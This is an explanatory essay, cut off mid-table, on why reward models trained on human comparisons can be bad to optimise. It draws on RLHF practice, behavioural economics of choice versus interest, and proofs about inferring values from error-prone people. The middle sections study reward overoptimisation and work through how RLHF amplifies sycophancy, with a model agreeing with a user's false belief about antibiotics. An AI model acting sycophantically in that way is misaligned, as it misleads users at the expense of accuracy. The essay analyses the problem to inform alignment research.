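# Why a reward model that predicts human preferences well can be a bad thing to optimise

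## Predicting a judgement and being worth maximising

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Developers train it to predict which of two answers a person will prefer, by giving that answer the higher score. They then train a second model, the one that talks to users, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it as an important tool for deploying recent machine-learning systems.

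The method is useful for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula. Developers use automatic checks as rewards where they have them, such as tests for code, but no program can check whether advice is tactful. Most people can still say which of two attempts they like better.

To predict preferences well, a reward model's score only has to match what people choose between ordinary pairs of answers, including their mistakes. A model that developers judge this way is a descriptive model. To be worth maximising, the score also has to be right about whatever unusual answers training turns up, and the choices it predicts have to be good ones. Economists draw a related distinction between revealed preference (the ranking of options that would explain someone's observed choices) and normative preference (what serves that person's actual interests or considered aims). *The Alignment Ceiling*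 (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) pointed out that RLHF assumes a trained reward model is suitable to optimise. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) kept the name "reward model" as a description of how developers use these models "rather than an accurate representation of human values".

### From comparisons to a score

OpenAI's InstructGPT project is the standard early example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers for the language model GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, and the reward model learned which answer they preferred in each pair (a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs). While collecting this data, the researchers asked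 the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. For the final evaluation they asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model therefore learned from judgements made under different instructions from those used in the final evaluation.

Other developers ask how strongly one answer is preferred, on a five-point or eight-point scale, then usually discard the strength and keep only the winner. Some show users two answers during a conversation, or collect thumbs up and thumbs down. Both answers in a comparison may be wrong, since the winner is only better than the alternatives beside it, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*.

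To turn wins and losses into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \text{logistic}(\beta(r(A) - r(B))) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Here r is the score and β is the rationality parameter, which measures how reliably a person's choices follow differences in value. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. At β = 1, an answer that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher wins 88% of the time. Only differences count, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. Halving β and doubling every score also leaves all the probabilities the same, so comparisons alone cannot separate β from the scale of the scores. Reward-model training in effect sets β to 1 and fits the scale of the scores to the data.

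To fit a reward model, developers take a language model, add a small final layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole model to minimise the average of −log logistic(r(winner) − r(loser)). Lambert derives this loss from the formula above in *Reward Modeling*, where the scores that minimise it are the ones that make the observed choices most probable. The loss doesn't depend on whether the raters chose well. If they pick A over B 62% of the time, it is smallest when A's score is 0.5 higher than B's, because logistic(0.5) ≈ 0.62.

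### Measuring how well it predicts

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out pairs, which are comparisons left out of training. Accuracy is the share of these pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose, so random guessing would get about 50%. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups and trained on four at a time. Their reward models reached 72.4% accuracy on contractors in the training groups and 69.6% on the group left out. Lambert and Calandra gave 60–75% as the usual maximum in practice.

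Disagreement among raters limits how high those figures can be. Ouyang's training contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A reward model can exceed that rate because it only has to guess one rater's choice, and it can do so by predicting the majority. If raters' choices vary independently, a perfect predictor would be right about 73% of the time if the disagreement is concentrated in evenly split pairs, and about 84% of the time if it is spread evenly over all pairs.

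Newer benchmarks are harder and measure something slightly different. In most of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The best model in the paper's comparison averaged 84.1% over six domains but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. The Ties domain has questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", where a good reward model should score "red" and "green" about equally and both above any wrong answer. The benchmark's labels come from checking programs, language-model judges and manual review, not from raters' favourites. A reward model that had learned its raters' mistakes could therefore do well on held-out pairs but badly on this benchmark, at least where somebody can establish which answer is correct.

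### Turning the score into a target

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the language model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This changes no weights, and a larger n means stronger selection.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model being trained is called the policy, and it is treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. If training maximised only the score, the policy could drift anywhere, so developers subtract a penalty based on the KL divergence, K, between the new policy and the one they started with. K is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the answers that the new policy gives. It is zero when the two policies are identical. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty "to mitigate overoptimization of the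 reward model".

Training then aims to maximise the average score minus K/t, where t is the optimisation strength. This problem has an exact solution. Multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(t × score), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, call the result π_t and the rescaling factor Z. The objective for any policy π works out as (log Z)/t minus (1/t) times the KL divergence of π from π_t, which is largest when π equals π_t. Real training only approximates this. (Some papers write β for t or for 1/t, neither of which has anything to do with the rationality parameter.)

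The proxy reward is the learned score that training optimises, and the gold reward is the score that a researcher treats as the truth when judging the result. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Researchers have measured this in controlled experiments.

### Fit error, judgement error and unsettled preference

**Fit error** means the reward model mispredicts people's judgements. Suppose longer answers usually won in the training data because they usually contained more information. When a user asks what time the pharmacy closes, the reward model scores four paragraphs on pharmacy opening hours above "At six", though any rater would have picked the short answer. Optimisation makes such mistakes more likely because it pushes the policy towards answers unlike those the raters compared. The remedy is to collect more comparisons, preferably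 of these new answers, and developers do this with answers from the current model.

**Judgement error** means that the reward model correctly predicts a judgement that is itself mistaken. Suppose a user asks for help splitting a restaurant bill. One answer is neat and confident but wrong by twelve pounds, while the other is clumsy but right. A rater in a hurry picks the neat one, and the reward model predicts that choice. A thousand more hurried raters would choose the same answer, but a rater who checked the arithmetic would not.

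In cases of **unsettled preference**, there may be no single fact about what the person wants that a model could get right. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert presents two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Someone might pick the first today and the second tomorrow without being mistaken on either day.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that ratings don't always reflect real preferences. They studied PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers out of 100. One rater had scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a stock friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model. Where a rater had judged near-identical exchanges, about a fifth of the pairs of scores differed by 15 points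 or more. The researchers examined the 44 such cases with identical text and attributed 57% to raters having no opinion to report and 32% to raters forming opinions on the spot. Because this sample is small and was chosen for its inconsistency, these percentages are weak evidence of how common the problem is across RLHF data.

Ghafouri and colleagues give two reasons not to treat these inconsistencies as noise or inattention that a lower β already allows for. The inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks, and the errors do not cancel. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of raters gave scores 13 points milder on average, though part of that gap might arise because a rater who marks nearly everything as very harmful also looks consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many RLHF comparisons probably do reflect stable preferences, especially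 those between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer, and they leave open whether filtering out inconsistent raters produces better reward models.

### A false belief, worked through

Judgement error alone can make a reward model bad to optimise. For example, a user believes that antibiotics will cure a cold and asks which one to request. The language model can either correct the user by explaining that antibiotics do not work on colds (true value 1), or agree and name an antibiotic (true value 0). Raters notice the difference in quality but also like agreement and add 1.5 for it, so they judge as though the agreeing answer were worth 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 and the correcting answer 1. With β = 1, they pick the agreeing answer logistic(1.5 − 1) = logistic(0.5) ≈ 62% of the time.

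With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the reward model learns a score of 1.5 for answers that agree and 1 for answers that don't, up to a constant that makes no difference. If 20% of the starting policy's answers agree, the odds of agreeing are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Optimisation at strength t multiplies those odds by exp(1.5t)/exp(t) = exp(0.5t).

- At t = 2 the odds become 0.25 × e¹ = 0.68, and the agreeing share is 0.68/1.68 = 40%.
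- At t = 8 the odds become 0.25 × e⁴ = 13.65, and the agreeing share is 13.65/14.65 = 93%.

The average true value is just the share of correcting answers. The average learned reward is 1 plus half the agreeing share.

| Optimisation strength t | Agreeing answers | Average learned reward | Average true value | KL divergence K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
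| 8 | 93% | 1.47 | 0.07 | 1.27 |

Best-of-n leads to the same result. The reward model selects an agreeing answer whenever the n answers include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.8ⁿ. This probability is 59% for n = 4 and 93% for n = 12.

The reward model in this example has no fit error. Its 62% accuracy in predicting the raters' choices on such pairs is the highest any model could achieve, and more comparisons from the same raters would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise. Different information would help, such as comparisons from raters who look up the facts.

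The outcome depends on the size of the bias and on the starting policy. If raters had added 0.9 for agreement, the correcting answer would still have scored 0.1 higher, and optimisation at t = 8 would have cut the agreeing share from 20% to 10%. A biased rater does harm here only if the bias is large enough to reverse the ranking. If only 1% of the starting policy's answers agree, the share is still under 3% at t = 2 but reaches 36% at t = 8.

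Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove the general version. (Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice.) Optimisation makes agreement with a false belief more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average of exp(t × score) than correcting ones, with both averages taken over the starting policy's answers. When there are many possible answers, a few agreeing ones with very high scores can make agreement more common at large t, even if agreeing answers score lower on average. The paper also derives the smallest penalty on agreement that stops the increase. In the antibiotics example this penalty is 0.5, which holds the agreeing share at 20%. Applying it requires a way to detect agreement with a false belief, which the comparisons do not provide.

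Shapira and colleagues then looked for the effect in public reward models. They took factual questions, added a cue that the user believed a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. So the mechanism is real, but on most of these prompts it reduced sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes from the preference data and not from a failure of reward modelling. Their theory implies this because it assumes a reward model with unlimited data. The experiment cannot confirm it, because a public reward model might favour agreement either because its raters did or because it fitted their preferences inaccurately.

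Separating those two explanations takes several kinds of evidence. Economists have studied where people's choices depart from their interests, and whether settled preferences lie behind those choices at all. This work bears on judgement error and unsettled preference, but it can't test fit error because it involves no reward models. One group of mathematical proofs concerns whether any amount of observed choice could separate a person's values from their mistakes, which is the purest form of the judgement error problem. Another group covers what happens when an optimiser maximises an imperfect reward. These proofs apply to both fit error and judgement error, but they assume a true reward to compare against, which may not exist if people's preferences are unsettled.

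Experiments that replace the human rater with an artificial judge isolate fit error, because the artificial judge's verdict is correct by definition. Studies of whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy it trains also mainly test fit error, except where their labels record correct answers instead of human choices. Experiments that compare raters' verdicts with known facts test judgement error directly. Deployed systems that companies train or rank on user approval show the consequences at full scale, but all three problems are present at once and usually cannot be cleanly separated.

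## What economists have found about choices and interests

Many American employers offer a 401(k) plan, a retirement account into which employees pay part of their wages and to which the employer often adds money of its own (a match). How many employees join depends heavily on how the employer asks. Laibson (2010), in *Revealed Preferences, Normative Preferences and Behavioral Welfare Economics*, gave these round figures for a typical firm, one year after employees start work:

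| What the employer does | Share of employees in the plan |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out unless they sign up | 40% |
| Leaves them out, but lets them join by ticking one box | 50% |
| Requires them to answer yes or no | 70% |
| Enrols them unless they opt out | 90% |

The procedures in these rows require different actions from employees but give them nearly the same options. Laibson asked which of the four figures is the normative preference but didn't choose one, because "normative debates can't be settled with only empirical evidence". A descriptive model given each firm's procedure could predict all four figures closely, but its predictions wouldn't show which figure is the normative preference.

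Field studies have found that defaults greatly affect whether employees join a retirement savings plan. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) reports on four companies that changed their default. Six months after being hired, 25–43% of employees were in the plan when they had to opt in, compared with 86–96% when the company enrolled them automatically. Three of the four companies offered a large match, so employees who stayed out gave up money. At two firms, a simplified form that let people accept one preset contribution rate and investment mix raised participation by 10 to 22 percentage points. The default comparisons are between employees hired under different rules, so they show how many people a default affects but can't identify those people.

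Employees' statements suggest the opt-in figure is too low. At one company, two-thirds of survey respondents said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to raise their contributions within two months, and almost none did. But inertia also keeps people in a plan their employer put them into, so the 90% figure may be too high.

When employees must choose whether to join a savings plan, almost nobody ends up in or out through inertia, so requiring a choice looks like the fairest test of what they want. At one company that tried it, new employees had 30 days to return a form. About 95% complied, some only after repeated reminders, and they chose savings rates that they would otherwise have taken three years to reach. But their answers are only as good as their knowledge at the time. In a model that Laibson presents, requiring a choice is the best policy when employees are well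 informed, prone to procrastinate, and different from one another in how much they ought to save. Otherwise a well-chosen default does better. The model also assumes that procrastination is a bias rather than a real taste for spending now, and enrolment figures cannot establish that.

### Where choices and interests come apart

Beshears and colleagues list five conditions that make people's choices a poor guide to their interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and decisions whose effects are spread over time. The enrolment figures illustrate passive choice. People accept a default because they keep putting off the decision, or because they interpret the default as advice.

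Complexity makes people delay, or settle for whatever is simplest. Each ten funds added to a plan's menu go with participation 1.5 to 2 points lower, and with an average allocation to shares 3.3 points lower. (These are comparisons across plans, which may differ in other ways.)

People learn to avoid some errors quickly through experience. Someone who pays a late fee on a rented video learns to return the next one on time, but people usually retire only once, so they can't use the experience to do better next time. They learn less from other people's misfortunes than from their own. When Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt, many of their employees lost retirement savings invested in company shares, yet workers at other American firms did little to reduce their holdings of their own employers' shares.

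Marketing persuades some investors to pay up to ten times as much as others for funds that track the same index of 500 American companies, and differences in customer service do not explain the gap. Beshears and colleagues find it harder to judge whether choosing a soft drink by its brand is a mistake. Buying Coke may not be a mistake for someone who prefers Pepsi in a blind tasting, because they may still enjoy Coke more when it comes from a Coke bottle.

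Choices spread over time cause a deeper problem, because one person can rank the same options differently at different times. Beshears and colleagues consider someone who gives full weight to what happens now and half weight to everything later. An investment takes away 4 units of well-being and brings 6 one period later. In advance, both the loss and the gain lie in the future, so the investment is worth −½ × 4 + ½ × 6 = +1 and the person plans to make it. When the day comes, the loss counts in full, so the investment is worth −4 + ½ × 6 = −1 and the person backs out. Someone who decides at noon to stop scrolling by ten that night, but is still scrolling at midnight, has the same conflict, which is one reason to worry about platforms that optimise engagement.

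Beshears and colleagues do not give up on behaviour as evidence. They describe six ways of using it to estimate interests, none of them ideal:

- Structural estimation fits a model of behaviour that includes people's biases, and then takes out whatever the economist regards as a bias. The result depends on the model and on that judgement.
- Active decisions force an explicit answer, as in the pension example. They reduce inertia but do nothing about ignorance.
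- Asymptotic choice gives more weight to what people do after long experience. New credit-card holders pay four times as much in fees as holders with at least four years' experience, and paying a fee cuts the chance of paying it again the next month by a third. This is little help with decisions that people make once.
- Aggregation averages over many people so that their individual slips cancel. Errors that most people share survive the averaging: workers on average rate their own employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund.
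- Self-reports take people's stated aims seriously. In American data from 2000, 70% of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41% had stopped for at least a day in the past year. Talk costs nothing, however, so economists have traditionally distrusted it.
- Informed preference looks at what experts advise or what trained people choose. The training has to be substantial. A two-page survey that explained the employer's match did not lead non-participants to join their plan.

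For pensions, several of these methods agree. Employees say they save too little, more of them join when they have to say whether they want to, and procrastination keeps early enrolment low where they must opt in. This is fairly good evidence that 40% enrolment is too low, but it does not favour 70% over 90%. Beshears and colleagues would have governments and employers advise people only where the measures roughly agree, and only if people remain free to ignore the advice. Where the measures conflict, they would let people choose for themselves.

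### A good predictor that makes a poor goal

Structural estimation needs a model of behaviour. For risky choices economists often use prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed. In this theory people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and not by the total wealth they end up with. With the parameter values that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the value of gaining or losing an amount x is:

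$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

The exponent of 0.88 means that a second $100 matters slightly less than the first. The factor of 2.25 makes a loss weigh more than twice as much as an equal gain. The full theory also replaces probabilities with "decision weights", which the following example omits.

Suppose someone can toss a fair coin to win $150 or lose $100. The gain has a value of 150^0.88 ≈ 82.2, and the loss −2.25 × 100^0.88 ≈ −129.5. The toss is therefore worth ½ × 82.2 − ½ × 129.5 ≈ −23.6, while refusing is worth zero. The model predicts a refusal, and most people do turn down bets like this, even though this one would win them $25 on average. By the formula, they would accept only if the prize exceeded about $251.

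Few people would want an adviser to maximise this quantity for them, because it changes with the wording. Suppose the adviser persuades the client to think of $100 as already gone, then offers a choice between getting it back for certain and tossing a coin for $250 or nothing. The client's possible final sums are the same as before, but every outcome now looks like a gain. The certain $100 is worth 57.5 and the toss is worth ½ × 250^0.88 ≈ 64.4, so the model predicts that the client will take the bet.

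This sensitivity helps the model predict, since real choices shift in this way. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which researchers gave some students a coffee mug and asked what price they would sell it for. Their median price was $7.12, while other students, who chose between a mug and money, valued it at a median of $3.12. An adviser who treated prospect-theory value as the goal could make either option score better by redescribing it.

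Many economists hold that people should maximise expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how good each final level of wealth would be. They would usually call refusing the original bet a mistake. With a logarithmic utility function, a common choice, anyone whose wealth W exceeds $300 should accept, because (W + 150)(W − 100) is greater than W² exactly when W is greater than 300. Habitually refusing is also expensive, since accepting 100 such tosses gains $2,500 on average, with less than a 2% chance of ending up behind.

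By the same formula, someone with $120 to last until payday is right to refuse the bet. A richer person might also refuse it, knowing the odds and correctly foreseeing how much losing $100 would hurt. Economists who judge choices by the chooser's own aims would find no error of fact or arithmetic there. But if the richer person overestimated how long the hurt would last, the refusal looks more like a mistake. An observer who sees only the refusal can't tell these cases apart.

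Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a correction in 2001, which Infante and colleagues examine. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's earlier, inconsistent answers to questions about risky treatments. Bleichrodt and his co-authors would fit prospect theory to those answers, remove the extra weight on losses, restore the true probabilities, and choose the treatment with the highest expected utility. Applied to the coin toss, the same correction gives ½ × 82.2 − ½ × 57.5 ≈ +12.3, so the adviser would accept the bet for a client who had refused it.

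### Ranking only what people choose consistently

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, working paper 2008, published 2009) proposes a more cautious approach that avoids guessing at hidden preferences. Option A counts as better than option B only if the person never chooses B when both are available.

Applying the rule requires a way to tell when two choices involve the same options. Bernheim and Rangel separate the options from what they call ancillary conditions, such as the time of the choice, the order of the list, or which option is the default. To tell them apart, they suggest asking what would change if someone else chose on the person's behalf. A car's colour would stay the same, so it is part of the option. "Picked by me at the last minute" would no longer be true, so timing is an ancillary condition.

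The resulting ranking can be incomplete, but it cannot be circular. Suppose it placed A above B, B above C, and C above A, and the person was offered all three. They couldn't choose B because A is available, C because B is available, or A because C is available. They would have nothing left to choose, yet people always end up with something (taking nothing counts as an option). Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other rule that ranks more pairs will sometimes overrule a choice.

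A drawback of the rule is that it may rank very few options. Suppose everyone who opts in to the pension plan would also say yes if required to answer, and would stay in if enrolled automatically. By Laibson's figures, 40% of employees are then in the plan and 10% are out of it under every procedure. For the other 50%, the outcome depends on which procedure the employer uses, so the rule ranks neither option above the other.

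For the mug, the rule gives a range. If one student behaved like both medians, the rule would count the mug as better than any sum below $3.12 and worse than any sum above $7.12, but would not rank it against sums in between. That is still enough to show that buying the student a mug would be worthwhile at $2 but not at $10. Bernheim and Rangel accept that when choices conflict badly their rankings "may be extremely coarse". They also prove that when the inconsistencies are small, the rule gives nearly the same answers as ordinary welfare economics.

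Bernheim and Rangel would sharpen the ranking by discarding suspect choices, meaning those that people made while misunderstanding their options. For example, American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right, and some die as a result. Their stepping out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit, so Bernheim and Rangel would ignore it and rely on what visitors do when they notice the traffic. They define a mistake as a suspect choice that contradicts what the person chooses when they understand the options. Discarding suspect choices can only add rankings, because it leaves fewer conflicts between choices.

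How far this helps with pensions depends on why people stay out. If an employee never read the form, they misunderstood the options, and an economist could fairly discard their choice. The case is harder when an employee understood the plan but kept putting off joining, since delay need not involve a false belief about the options. The two-page survey on the employer's match is some evidence that ignorance of the match is not the main cause, though such a short survey may have taught people very little. If economists discarded every choice that a default had shaped, only the forced answers would remain, and the rule would put 70% of employees in the plan and 30% out, a result that would depend mostly on the decision about what to discard.

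Someone who plans to invest and then backs out presents the same difficulty. One economist may discard the last-minute choice as a lapse of self-control. Another may discard the plan because people can properly appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel say that patterns of choice cannot resolve this. Asking people which of their choices should count doesn't help either, because they have to answer in advance, and whether to trust choices made in advance is the point in dispute. (Computer scientists have since proved a more general result, that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's values from their mistakes.)

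### The dispute over purified preferences

The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses the term "preference purification" for trying to work out what people would prefer if their reasoning were not distorted. Infante and colleagues object that this assumes there is a perfectly rational agent inside each person, and that human psychology merely obstructs that agent's preferences.

These economists accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. Households often fail to pick the cheapest of several tariffs for identical gas or electricity, and it is safe to assume they would rather pay less. The tariffs can be ranked by price, regardless of anyone's psychology. Their objection concerns cases with no such external ranking. In one example, a cafeteria customer called Joe takes either cream cake or fruit, depending on which is displayed more prominently.

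In *Nudge*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler call a decision bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these advantages but is otherwise exactly like Joe, who is inclined to take whichever of cake and fruit is at the front. SuperReasoner knows precisely what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it, but those facts do not determine how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If his reasoning leaves the cake and the fruit unranked, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following the same inclination as Joe. He could instead pick one arbitrarily and stick to it for consistency, but that would reveal nothing about Joe.

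They make a similar argument about risk, using a puzzle that the economist Maurice Allais devised. Many people prefer a guaranteed $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Expected utility theory rules out this combination. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference implies that 0.11 times the utility of $500,000 exceeds 0.10 times the utility of $2.5 million, and the second implies the reverse.

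Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, initially made both of these choices himself. He then redescribed the gambles as numbered lottery tickets, changed his mind about the second pair, and concluded that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with his reflections, but they doubt that this was the only correct way to remove the inconsistency, since he could have given up the other preference instead. They also argue that correcting people's decision weights, as Bleichrodt and his co-authors do, treats people as if they had misjudged probabilities that the experimenter had just told them.

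Hausman replied that economists need not imagine an inner agent. If Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges, that is ordinary evidence that he prefers fruit. He added that economists could run experiments that present the options without bias. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answered both points in *'On the Econ within'*. Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but when he is hungry and short of money in the cafeteria, he might equally regret having to settle for the fruit. Treating his judgement at the mirror as the true one assumes what Hausman has to show. As for unbiased experiments, researchers can ask people to choose between two options or to put a price on each. Neither method is obviously biased, yet for some pairs of options they systematically produce opposite rankings.

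*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification in another way. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than to the reasoning that produced them. An economist can then look for a coherent set of preferences without claiming that a flawless reasoner already holds them. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it does not by itself show which coherent set to choose when several would fit, which was the difficulty in Savage's case.

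In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2021) agrees with much of the objection but defends Bernheim and Rangel against it. Thoma argues that if purified preferences are actual states of mind, it is implausible that everyone who chooses inconsistently has a consistent set of them. If they are only what the person would want under ideal conditions, they may have little to do with what that person wants now. Thoma instead starts from desires about particular features, such as wanting a snack to be tasty, healthy and cheap. People form a preference from these desires when they have to choose, and they can get it wrong by their own standards. For example, a vegetarian with a sweet tooth might pass over a mince pie, unaware that it contains no meat. Where the desires are too vague to rank two snacks, Thoma thinks there is no underlying preference to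 discover and would leave the snacks unranked.

Thoma's version makes the gaps in Bernheim and Rangel's ranking easier to accept, because gaps are to be expected where preferences are unsettled. But an employer still has to choose an enrolment procedure, and half of the workforce will enrol or not depending on that choice.

Sugden (2021) still objects to assuming that people have an inner rational agent, and puts people's opportunities before their welfare. As Thoma describes Sugden's criterion, people are better off whenever they gain options and lose none. This avoids having to decide what Joe really wants, but it leaves many comparisons open. All four ways of running the pension plan offer nearly the same options, so the criterion gives little reason to prefer one.

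### Experience as a rival standard

Economists could instead ask how outcomes feel to the people who live through them. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome has in someone's choices, from experienced utility, the pleasure or pain it brings. Their example is a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives a painful electric shock. Each morning the patient has forgotten the shock and is indifferent between them. The patient's choices therefore reveal no preference, even though the toaster that gives shocks has lower experienced utility.

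Kahneman and his co-authors propose recording how good or bad each moment feels and adding up the moments. When people look back on an episode, however, their overall judgement closely follows the average of how they felt at its most intense moment and at its end, and its length hardly matters. This is known as the peak–end rule. In a study at a Toronto hospital, patients reported their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. Their later ratings of the whole procedure had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak–end average and only 0.03 with duration, even though the procedures varied widely in length around an average of 23 minutes.

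Adding pain to a procedure can therefore improve a patient's memory of it. Suppose a patient rates the pain of three minutes at 2, 5 and 8 out of 10. The total is 15, and the peak–end average is (8 + 8)/2 = 8. A fourth minute at 4 raises the total to 19 but lowers the peak–end average to (8 + 4)/2 = 6. Researchers tested this on 682 patients, leaving the instrument in place for about an extra minute in a randomly chosen half of them. The extra minute was mildly uncomfortable, but for many patients it was less painful than the moments before it. The half given the extra minute rated the procedure significantly better overall. A hospital trying to maximise its patients' ratings would so have a reason to prolong the examination.

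In related experiments, people who had to repeat one of several episodes generally chose the one they remembered most favourably. Kahneman and colleagues consider it an error to choose more total discomfort. Bernheim and Rangel could reach the same conclusion by discarding the choice, if there were evidence that the person had misjudged what the longer procedure would be like. It would be harder to overrule someone who knew about the extra minute and still wanted the gentler memory. Memories are experiences too, and Kahneman and colleagues allow a holiday and the stories told about it afterwards to count as one extended outcome.

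Adding up moments requires its own assumptions. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, questions two of them: separability, under which the contribution of one moment does not depend on the others, and time neutrality, under which a moment counts the same whenever it comes. Someone might prefer a hard year followed by a good one to the same moments with the good year first. Adding up moments rates the two orders equally, but the person is not obviously confused. Bernheim objects more broadly that measuring well-being directly raises serious conceptual difficulties, and prefers to define welfare by choice. Infante and colleagues point out that, in practice, most data on happiness come from people's judgements of their own lives, which shift with whatever they happen to be thinking about.

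Kahneman and colleagues apply their standard only where "a separate value judgment" has already made experience a relevant criterion. Most people would probably accept that judgement for a short medical procedure. A pension is different, because someone may save to leave money to their children and never experience the result. Even for employees who care only about their own comfort, how retirement felt can't be recorded until decades after they have to decide whether to join.

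## Proofs about inferring preferences from people who make mistakes

Economists who disagree about which choices are mistakes usually have only a few choices per person to work from. A machine-learning system could have a much fuller record of someone's behaviour, but the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that even a complete record would not remove the main difficulty in working out what that person really values.

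In the "easy" version of the problem, the researcher has unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The researcher must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers this version wide open, even though the table perfectly predicts the person's behaviour.

The difficulty comes from wanting an AI system to do better than the person. A system that copies a bookkeeper perfectly also copies the bookkeeper's mistakes. To improve on the bookkeeper, it has to identify which entries were mistakes, and predicting the entries more accurately doesn't achieve that. Christiano calls the model of human error "the main affair" because it determines which parts of the person's behaviour the system keeps and which it corrects.

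RLHF avoids part of this argument. People can recognise a good answer that they could not have written, so a policy can write better answers than its raters could. But the reward model still copies the raters' judgements, and it allows only for the random errors in the Bradley–Terry model. Christiano objects that people are not rational agents plus noise. If there is any principled answer to what the human brain is optimising, it is probably something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean when they ask about human values.

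Simple error models work in narrow domains. Someone driving from one place to another behaves roughly rationally, and most of their mistakes can be described as random slips. Christiano doubts that such models could work for designing a city or running a company. Progress in cognitive science might show that the question of what a person wants "wasn't well defined", which would make it a case of unsettled preference.

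### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a theorem about inferring preferences from people who make mistakes. It describes a person by a reward, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns that reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's good reasoning, biases and slips. A planner and a reward are compatible with someone's behaviour if the planner, given that reward, produces exactly that behaviour. The paper assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation would add nothing.

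Every possible reward is compatible with any behaviour. The one-line proof chooses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever reward it receives.

For example, suppose a rater would always pick the neat restaurant bill with the wrong total, the short reply about the pharmacy's closing time and the answer about the cold that names an antibiotic. Here are five accounts of this rater. The numbers show how much more the rater values the chosen answer than the rejected one.

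| Account | Planner | Bill | Pharmacy | Cold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | Picks the answer with the higher reward | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Always wrong | Picks the answer with the lower reward | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Indifferent | Makes these three picks whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sometimes fooled | Picks the higher reward, unless the other answer is neater or agrees with the user | −1 | +1 | −1 |
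| Sometimes fooled, reversed | Picks the lower reward, unless the other answer is neater or agrees with the user | +1 | −1 | +1 |

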